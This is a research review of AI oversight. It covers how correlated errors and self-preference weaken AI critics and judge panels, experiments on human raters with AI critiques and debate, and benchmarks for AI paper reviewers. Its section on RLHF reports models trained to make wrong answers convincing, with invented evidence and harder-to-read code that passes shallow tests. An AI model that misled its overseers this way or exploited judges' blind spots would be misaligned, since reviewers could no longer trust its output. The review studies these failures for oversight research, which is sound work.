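Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, using five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the entry test. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

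Many programs used the same faulty geometric shortcut. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using programs from different companies and in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

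Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting did little about the shared mistake. The worst of the 17,296 possible trios still failed 419 times, close to the 429 failures of a program at the 95th percentile. A panel of critics should likewise help most when one critic is unusually poor and least when all of them miss the same errors.

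### Language models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. Their main data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

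Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. Models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

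This measure differs from error correlation because it leaves out how often the models fail on the same questions. But it matters for critics that solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If both models get a question wrong but give different answers, the critic can still flag the mismatch. At the rate on Helm, the answers would differ in 40% of joint errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that combines both kinds of overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the rest by the largest agreement possible beyond chance. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

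One study found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is worrying for AI oversight because people rely on AI checkers most when the generator is very capable. Part of the trend may come from errors in the benchmarks, though. If the answer key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

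Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models. They did this because more accurate models could both resemble good judges and deserve higher scores. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

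Kim and colleagues explain how such inflated scores arise. A judge that relies on its own answer marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also marks down models better than itself, since it can't recognise correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli measured how much shared errors reduce the effective size of a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, gave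 2.16.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes helped little, as expected if the judges made the same mistakes.

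Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that a label was correct. The nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected accuracy would have been above 99.9%. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong but they did not all choose the same label. A developer who sent only disputed items to a person would catch those 22 but miss the 29 on which the judges agreed on a wrong answer.

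Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but the correlation was still 0.44, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Some of the correlation may come from the choice of items. Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on, and a judge that picks a reasonable minority reading counts as wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human disagreement explained 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Item difficulty could still be the cause, because some items may be hard for language models but easy for people.

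Human panels looked better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten labels, but this comparison favours people. Kohli drew the human labels at random from the same pool that defined the correct answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items.

Asking one model several times helps even less than asking several models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by repeatedly asking a single judge which of two responses followed an instruction better. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Under Kish's formula, five samples would be worth at most 1.1 independent votes for Qwen and about 1.4 for MiniMax.

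The smallest Qwen model went from 46.3% accuracy with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is weak evidence about voting, because a judge that does worse than a coin toss shouldn't gain from it. The predictions of the juries' accuracy in general are more informative. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of about 8 percentage points on this task, and accounting for correlation reduced this to less than 1 point. Juries of different models also did worse than independence predicts.

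### Looking inside the models

A model's internal activations sometimes contain more information about whether a claim is true than its answer does. Researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to separate true claims from false ones. If two models give the same wrong answers but represent the claims differently internally, using probes might make their errors somewhat more independent.

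Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models from five families and five datasets of claims. They counted *false agreements*, the false claims that both models in a pair accept. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold for the models' answers so that answers and probes accepted the same share of claims. False agreements made up 13.3% of false claims with answers and 9.1% with probes.

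Almost all of this gain came from the probes making fewer mistakes. Their mistakes were about as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). Disagreement between the probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, because the other probe often made the same ones.

The researchers then trained a detector to find false agreements among the claims that both probes accepted. It worked fairly well on familiar datasets, but did no better with both models' activations than with one model's. A good truth probe alone did better than the detector. For oversight, this suggests building a more accurate probe before looking for special signs of shared error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any.

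### Models that prefer their own work

A critic built on the same model as the generator finds the same questions hard, and it may also be lenient towards text that resembles its own, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and that models better at recognising them had a stronger bias. Additional training could strengthen both tendencies.

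Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a separate estimate of the answer's quality. A judge that gives its own answer 9 out of 10 has a bias of 2 points if the separate estimate is 7, and no bias if the estimate is 9.

Models' bias toward their own answers varies in size and even in direction. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one dataset, the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. A developer would need to test a given model to know whether it favours its own work.

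Hiding the generator's name doesn't remove a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions without being told which model wrote each one, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, and removing the written scoring criteria didn't weaken it. These results suggest that judges favour a certain kind of answer, whether or not they recognise which model wrote it.

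A critic needs to catch flaws, which is different from ranking good answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave models only known wrong answers to questions about medical images, without showing which model had produced each one. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each generator's errors were.

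Lu and colleagues found the same pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Among the trained chat and reasoning models, better problem solvers were also better at judging answers overall. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Self-checking brought the smallest gains, especially for the strong reasoning models. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving problems, so the remaining mistakes are ones the same model has already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in 1–2% of those from two older families.

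### What mixing model families gains

If models are lenient towards related models, using a critic from another company seems likely to help. Lu and colleagues found that it does, with larger gains from checking across model families than within a family. The gains shrank as the critic's typical solutions became more similar to the generator's.

Kohli, however, found that the average correlation between judges was almost as high across model families (0.39) as within them (0.44). The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, below the 2.1 expected from seven judges with average correlation.

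In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because some of the models available only for cross-family pairs were less accurate. When the researchers left those models out, the benefit of mixing families was still one percentage point at most.

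These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different setups. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims, so neither could favour its own writing. Lu and colleagues had one model check another's solutions, which is closer to a critic reviewing a generator's work. A critic from another family should therefore help more with self-preference than with errors on questions that are hard for all models.

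The critic's accuracy still matters at least as much as where it comes from. The table applies the two correlations, 0.36 and 0.26, to the generator that errs on 20% of items.

| Critic | Blind on | Error correlation | Items with a missed flaw | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 12.6% | 37% |
| Other family, equally good | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |
| Other family, weaker | 40% | 0.26 | 13.1% | 35% |
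| Same family, better | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |

Using a critic from a different model family raises recall from 37% to 46%, but this gain disappears if the new critic is blind on 40% of items. False agreement in the probe experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair of models and the dataset, a much larger difference than the one between families. Company name alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a critic. A better method is to collect known errors by the generator and test several critics on them, since recall on those errors reflects both the critic's accuracy and its overlap with the generator.

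### From labelled questions to research

Nearly all of these studies use questions with a short answer and an answer key. Research review is different, so the correlation between generator and critic errors could be lower or higher there.

The rate of shared errors could be lower in research review than in these studies because the critic has more chances to catch a mistake. A multiple-choice question offers only one, while a flaw in an experiment may show up in the methods, the code and an appendix. A developer can also tell the critic to assume that something is wrong and look for it, whereas most of the judges in these studies only had to give a label or a verdict. A critic also doesn't need to know the right answer to see that a control experiment is missing.

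Other factors may raise the correlation. The critic reads the generator's argument before judging, and a fluent argument may lead it to the same conclusion. Both models probably learned from much of the same literature, including its mistaken assumptions. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Judging whether an honesty test measures honesty is closer to answering a factual question, because a critic that shares the generator's misconception about honesty has no simple procedure for exposing it.

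Another limitation is that most of these measurements come from models that are at least a year old, and some of the largest measurements include many models that were weak even then. If errors keep converging as models become more capable, current models may share more of them. But a current critic may also miss fewer errors overall, and under the formula this can offset a higher correlation.

Researchers can partly measure shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models' answers supported were false, and this check alone could prove a rate of between 2% and 11%. In alignment research, one could ask two critics whether a result supports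 a method's safety and, separately, whether it fails to. But the check can't detect a shared error when both critics accept the same false claim and reject its opposite, which is the more dangerous case.

Researchers could measure the correlation more directly by starting with flaws in a generator's research that were found by other means, such as a failed replication. They could give a critic the original work and compare its recall on those flaws with its recall on errors planted at random. If the critic found 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, and the generator erred on 20% of items, the formula would give a correlation of 0.22. The true figure would probably be higher, because the sample would not include flaws that everyone had missed.

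## Experiments in which people judged work with and without AI critiques

A critic that finds a flaw is useful only if the person reading its critique understands the point and acts on it. Researchers can directly measure how critiques affect readers by having people judge the same kind of work with and without AI help, on tasks where the researchers know the right answer. This method can't be used on open questions, such as whether passing an honesty test means that a model will be honest in deployment.

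### Summaries with hidden flaws

Saunders and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants received a text of a few thousand words and a short summary of one aspect of it, then listed every flaw they could find in the summary, with no time limit. Some worked without critiques, while others saw up to eight from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. On summaries that the model had written, people found a flaw in 54% of cases when working alone and in 78% with critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often omissions, but people also found more serious ones. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so a model can help people find flaws in its own work despite having the same blind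 spots in both roles.

People may adopt false AI critiques, so a longer list of flaws doesn't prove that they judged better. To test this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Readers with AI critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them. The summary writers also judged whether the readers' other critiques were valid, and approved 71% of those from assisted readers and 73% of those from unassisted readers.

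Recall therefore rose while precision stayed about the same. But assisted readers wrote more critiques, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which at those precisions means that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Even with help, readers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

In one example from the study, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it was set in a video game. A reader can confirm the critique in seconds by checking the story, which ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", but few critiques of research are this easy to confirm.

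### Bugs in code

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to produce critiques that this model scored highly.

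The planted bugs gave raters a known bug to check critiques against. Without a known bug, a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure objection is correct, and may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Raters agreed with each other less on unaltered code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although the researchers measured this with GPT-4 as the judge instead of people.

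The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors, and more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mostly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries involved. They add that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT.

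CriticGPT also invented bugs, though less often than ChatGPT. Both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors did, and the researchers describe the remaining rate as "still quite high".

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They mostly kept or deleted comments and seldom added any. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors were mainly filtering CriticGPT's output, which improves precision but doesn't catch the flaws that CriticGPT missed.

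The system also has a setting that trades recall against precision. For each answer it generates 28 candidate critiques, each made up of quoted passages with comments, and picks the one with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 0.7. The short critique ranks higher without a bonus, but a bonus of 0.2 per comment brings the totals to 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one ranks higher. Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more false alarms, and a developer can choose the balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. At the same level of completeness, contractors working with the critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone did at any bonus setting.

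McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic raised a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave such low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the second reviewers read its objections before judging them.

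Both OpenAI experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of what critics can find. The programs in the second were short, usually a single block of code, whereas current agents write entire projects. Critics have improved a great deal since then, but the people who read their critiques have not. Later experiments are therefore more informative about whether readers can tell a good critique from a bad one.

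### Arguing for both answers

One way to protect readers from a misleading critique is to also show them the opposing case. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

The first results with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 people 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw short excerpts selected to support each answer, and a third group saw the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. People did best with excerpts but no arguments and worst with only the story, so the arguments did not help. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*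 (2022), the team added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments.

Freelance writers produced the arguments in the first of these experiments, so the experiment tested the debate format more than the skill of AI debaters. The time limit was also very short, although pilot tests that allowed 60 to 120 seconds gave nearly the same results.

Debate looked better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts and cited sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one verdict and is wrong half the time.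 Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

In the consultancy sessions, 51% of people who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI consultant argued against it. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 75% changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one.

Suppose a critic's objections were equally persuasive and a share *p* of them were correct. Each objection to a reader's view would then fix a mistake with probability 0.75*p* and create one with probability 0.51(1 − *p*). These probabilities are equal when *p* is about 40%, which was the precision of the checker that screened 1,000 papers for leaked test data. Its reports would therefore create about as many mistakes as they fixed. If leaks were ten times rarer and precision fell to 6%, every 100 reports would fix four or five mistakes and create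 48. In practice, readers would probably learn to distrust a critic like that, and a claim about leaked data is easier to check than one about COVID-19. But a critic with many false alarms can still be worse than none, even if its recall is high.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants, split across five arrangements, judged claims about little-known scientific developments such as mirror life. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

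This is weaker support for debate than it appears. Each question had two answers, so guessing would give 50%, but the debate group happened to start well below that and so had more mistakes to correct than the consultancy group. The final gap of nine percentage points could also be due to chance, since each group had about 100 people.

Groups did better than individuals. When several people watched the same debate and voted separately, with confident votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

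For AI judges, the results depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate format that helps people may therefore not help a weaker AI system that replaces them as the judge. Earlier work that Carro and colleagues review suggests that debate succeeds only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

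### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The people in these experiments judged models that had not been trained against them specifically. In practice, developers often train models on human ratings, which creates the optimisation pressure described earlier. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this pressure on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method for training a model to give answers that people rate highly.

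The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write Python programs. They rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, which was similar to how people had checked code in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | After training |
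|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all the judges' tests, and their code was harder to read. On the stories, the models invented better evidence and contradicted themselves less. Judges spent slightly more time on the trained models' programs but still made more mistakes.

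These were 7-billion-parameter models, and judges with more time might have resisted better. The experiment also didn't include critics, but a critic trained only on approval would be under the same pressure. CriticGPT's planted bugs are a partial safeguard because they let raters see whether a critique caught the known bug, but they give raters less help in judging other bugs the critique reports in the same code.

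### Relying on the assistant too much

People can also trust an AI system too much even when it hasn't been trained to mislead them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model they could consult was right most of the time. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. But the model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

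Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when people most need help.

The researchers then recruited 106 freelancers, gave them 48 questions each and paid them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also got GPT-4's list of points to look up. Experts judged that at least one of these points was likely to lead a reader towards the truth when the answer was wrong. Yet the group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

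This is a serious problem for the idea that a critic only has to show people where to look. For example, the list for a Lojban question included an instruction to look up the exact meaning of two words, but not what to conclude from it. Important points were also mixed with unimportant ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot did worse. One explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once a model can answer every question the person can.

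Supervising an AI agent that writes code is closer to the work of an alignment researcher. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

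Confidence was more informative in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of the time overall. Confidence may have been more informative here because the debate had just shown people the best case against their answer, whereas the programmers had to think of the counter-evidence themselves.

### Leaving out the verdict

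One way to keep people from deferring to an AI system's verdict is to hide it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested what to show raters instead. The raters fact-checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual human raters averaged 75.1% and their majority vote reached 80.6%.

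On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the other 1,638, where the AI system was right about 92% of the time. The combined verdicts were right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences. This worked because the people and the AI system made some of their errors on different sentences, and because the AI system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

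The researchers also tested whether the AI system could help people with the sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using different raters for each. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI system's hidden verdict was right, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

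When raters also saw the AI system's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time if the system was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong. Showing raters two full cases for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt. This agrees with the story experiments of Parrish and colleagues, where excerpts helped but arguments didn't.

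A majority vote among raters who saw the evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the group included people from earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced raters averaged 82.7% without any help, and combining their votes with the AI verdicts gave 90.3%. By then, showing them the evidence no longer changed their accuracy significantly, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI system's confidence, made them less accurate.

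The lesson for AI critics is to show people the relevant lines of code or data first and give an opinion later, if at all. But this only works when people can see the problem from the evidence alone. If a control experiment is missing, for example, there is nothing to quote, so the critic has to explain why the omission matters.

### Critiques of critiques

Leike proposes having another critic review a critique when readers can't judge it themselves. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of critique is easier to judge in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They had 32 graduates work on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, people answered a question themselves. At the second, they read two other people's answers, wrote a critique of them and gave their own answer. At the third, they read two of these critiques,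 wrote a critique of those and again gave their own answer.

Accuracy rose at each level, but each final answer also took more total work. The fairest comparison is therefore with a vote among several first critiques that together took about the same effort.

| Task | Own answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
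| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The last two columns always differ by fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the benefit of the third level may therefore come from the additional work, and only the mathematics results show much sign that critiques of critiques are better than a vote.

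The same people then judged the work of AI models on harder questions. In mathematics, they got 43.8% right alone, and a large Qwen model got 63.3%. People got 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, and 70.3% after also reading two of its critiques, but a further level of AI critiques lowered their score to 65.6%. On an English test, the model got 65.6%. People got 67.2% after reading its answers, 64.1% with critiques as well, and 71.9% with the further level. People usually improved on the model's first answers, but their scores didn't rise steadily with more levels of critique.

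The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for studying how critiques help, but it leaves out the mistakes the model makes every time, which a critic built on the same model would probably share.

When AI models filled every role, critiques seldom improved much on the first answers. On difficult mathematics questions, a mid-sized Qwen model's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique and to 35.9% with three. When both answers it was comparing were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Current models may well do better, but a research team most needs a critic when both answers are wrong.

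### From these tasks to alignment research

None of these experiments had people judge alignment research, though two recent studies come close. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether AI models, not people, could pick the sounder of two experimental designs in machine-learning research. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), people and ChatGPT 5.1 critiqued a conference manuscript, but the study had only four newly recruited reviewers, far too few to measure how much critiques help.

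Some alignment research resembles the tasks where critiques worked. If a critic lists 300 test scenarios that also appear in the training data, a researcher can open both files and compare. CriticGPT's comment on one program was similarly easy to check. The program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a programmer can confirm by trying "/safedir2".

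An objection that the scenarios look too artificial to predict real behaviour is more like the questions about Lojban. The researcher can spend 20 minutes looking into it and end up more confident in whatever she already believed. A second critic that argues the opposite might keep her from accepting a bad objection too easily, but she would still have to decide which critic is right.

Alignment researchers would also differ from the readers in most of these experiments, who were crowdworkers or freelancers without special knowledge of the subject. Researchers can judge more of the objections, so they should be better at discarding false alarms. They also notice more flaws unaided, which leaves less for a critic to add, as happened when the fact-checkers gained experience.

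A direct test would give alignment researchers a mix of sound papers and papers later found to be flawed, and give half of the researchers AI critiques as well. Without the sound papers, the test couldn't measure false alarms. The critic must not have learned about the flaws in training, which rules out many well-known mistakes. The hardest part would be agreeing on which conceptual papers are sound.

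## Tests of AI reviewers on papers with known errors

Researchers can measure an automated reviewer's recall by planting errors in papers, for example by flipping a sign in a proof or deleting the description of a control group. They can also collect papers that were later corrected or retracted.

Documented errors are real, but they take a lot of work to prepare. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraction notes often don't specify the exact error, so people have to track it down. SPOT, a collection made this way, has 91 errors in 83 papers. A planted error comes with an exact description, and the experimenter chooses its type and severity. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that a reviewer with web access also can't look up a planted error, but may find the retraction notice for a retracted paper.

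Another model usually reads the finished review and decides whether it identifies the planted error. This seems to work well. Xi and colleagues' automated scoring differed from the human verdict in only seven of 253 cases where two annotators agreed.

### A hundred errors in ten papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models detected his first set too easily, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. He removed a necessary statistical transformation from one paper, and from another the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure.

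GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would have asked whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

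GPT-5.5 caught 71% of the errors, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, so its precision is unknown. It made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments must have been right, because the original papers also had flaws. But if half of those other comments were wrong, a researcher would have to discard about 22 false alarms per paper. The systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments, so part of the difference between them may come from how many comments they made.

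He also spot-checked the 100 planted errors instead of verifying each by hand, so a few may not be real errors. Newer models have replaced the ones he tested between March and June 2026 and will probably catch more. The errors the systems missed are therefore more informative than the systems' ranking.

### What raises recall

A developer can improve a reviewer without changing the underlying model. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, using the system they had built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Their benchmark, SPECS, consists of 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference. In each version, a model weakened one aspect of the paper: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance.

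The simple reviewer wrote its review from a single prompt. The staged system assessed the paper in each of the five respects in turn, then drafted, criticised and revised its review. It could run Python code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the literature when judging significance.

| Altered aspect | One prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
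| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The staged system had higher recall for every kind of error, but it left some of the errors it found out of its final review. The stage that examined significance caught 53% of the errors of that kind, while the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes the same problem in a system built on a small model. It caught 27% of the reasoning errors planted in 115 papers, and some of the errors missing from its review were in its working log. As in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a model may detect more than its critique reports. Here the fix is easier, because a developer can read the log or have the system report everything in it, though this would make the review longer.

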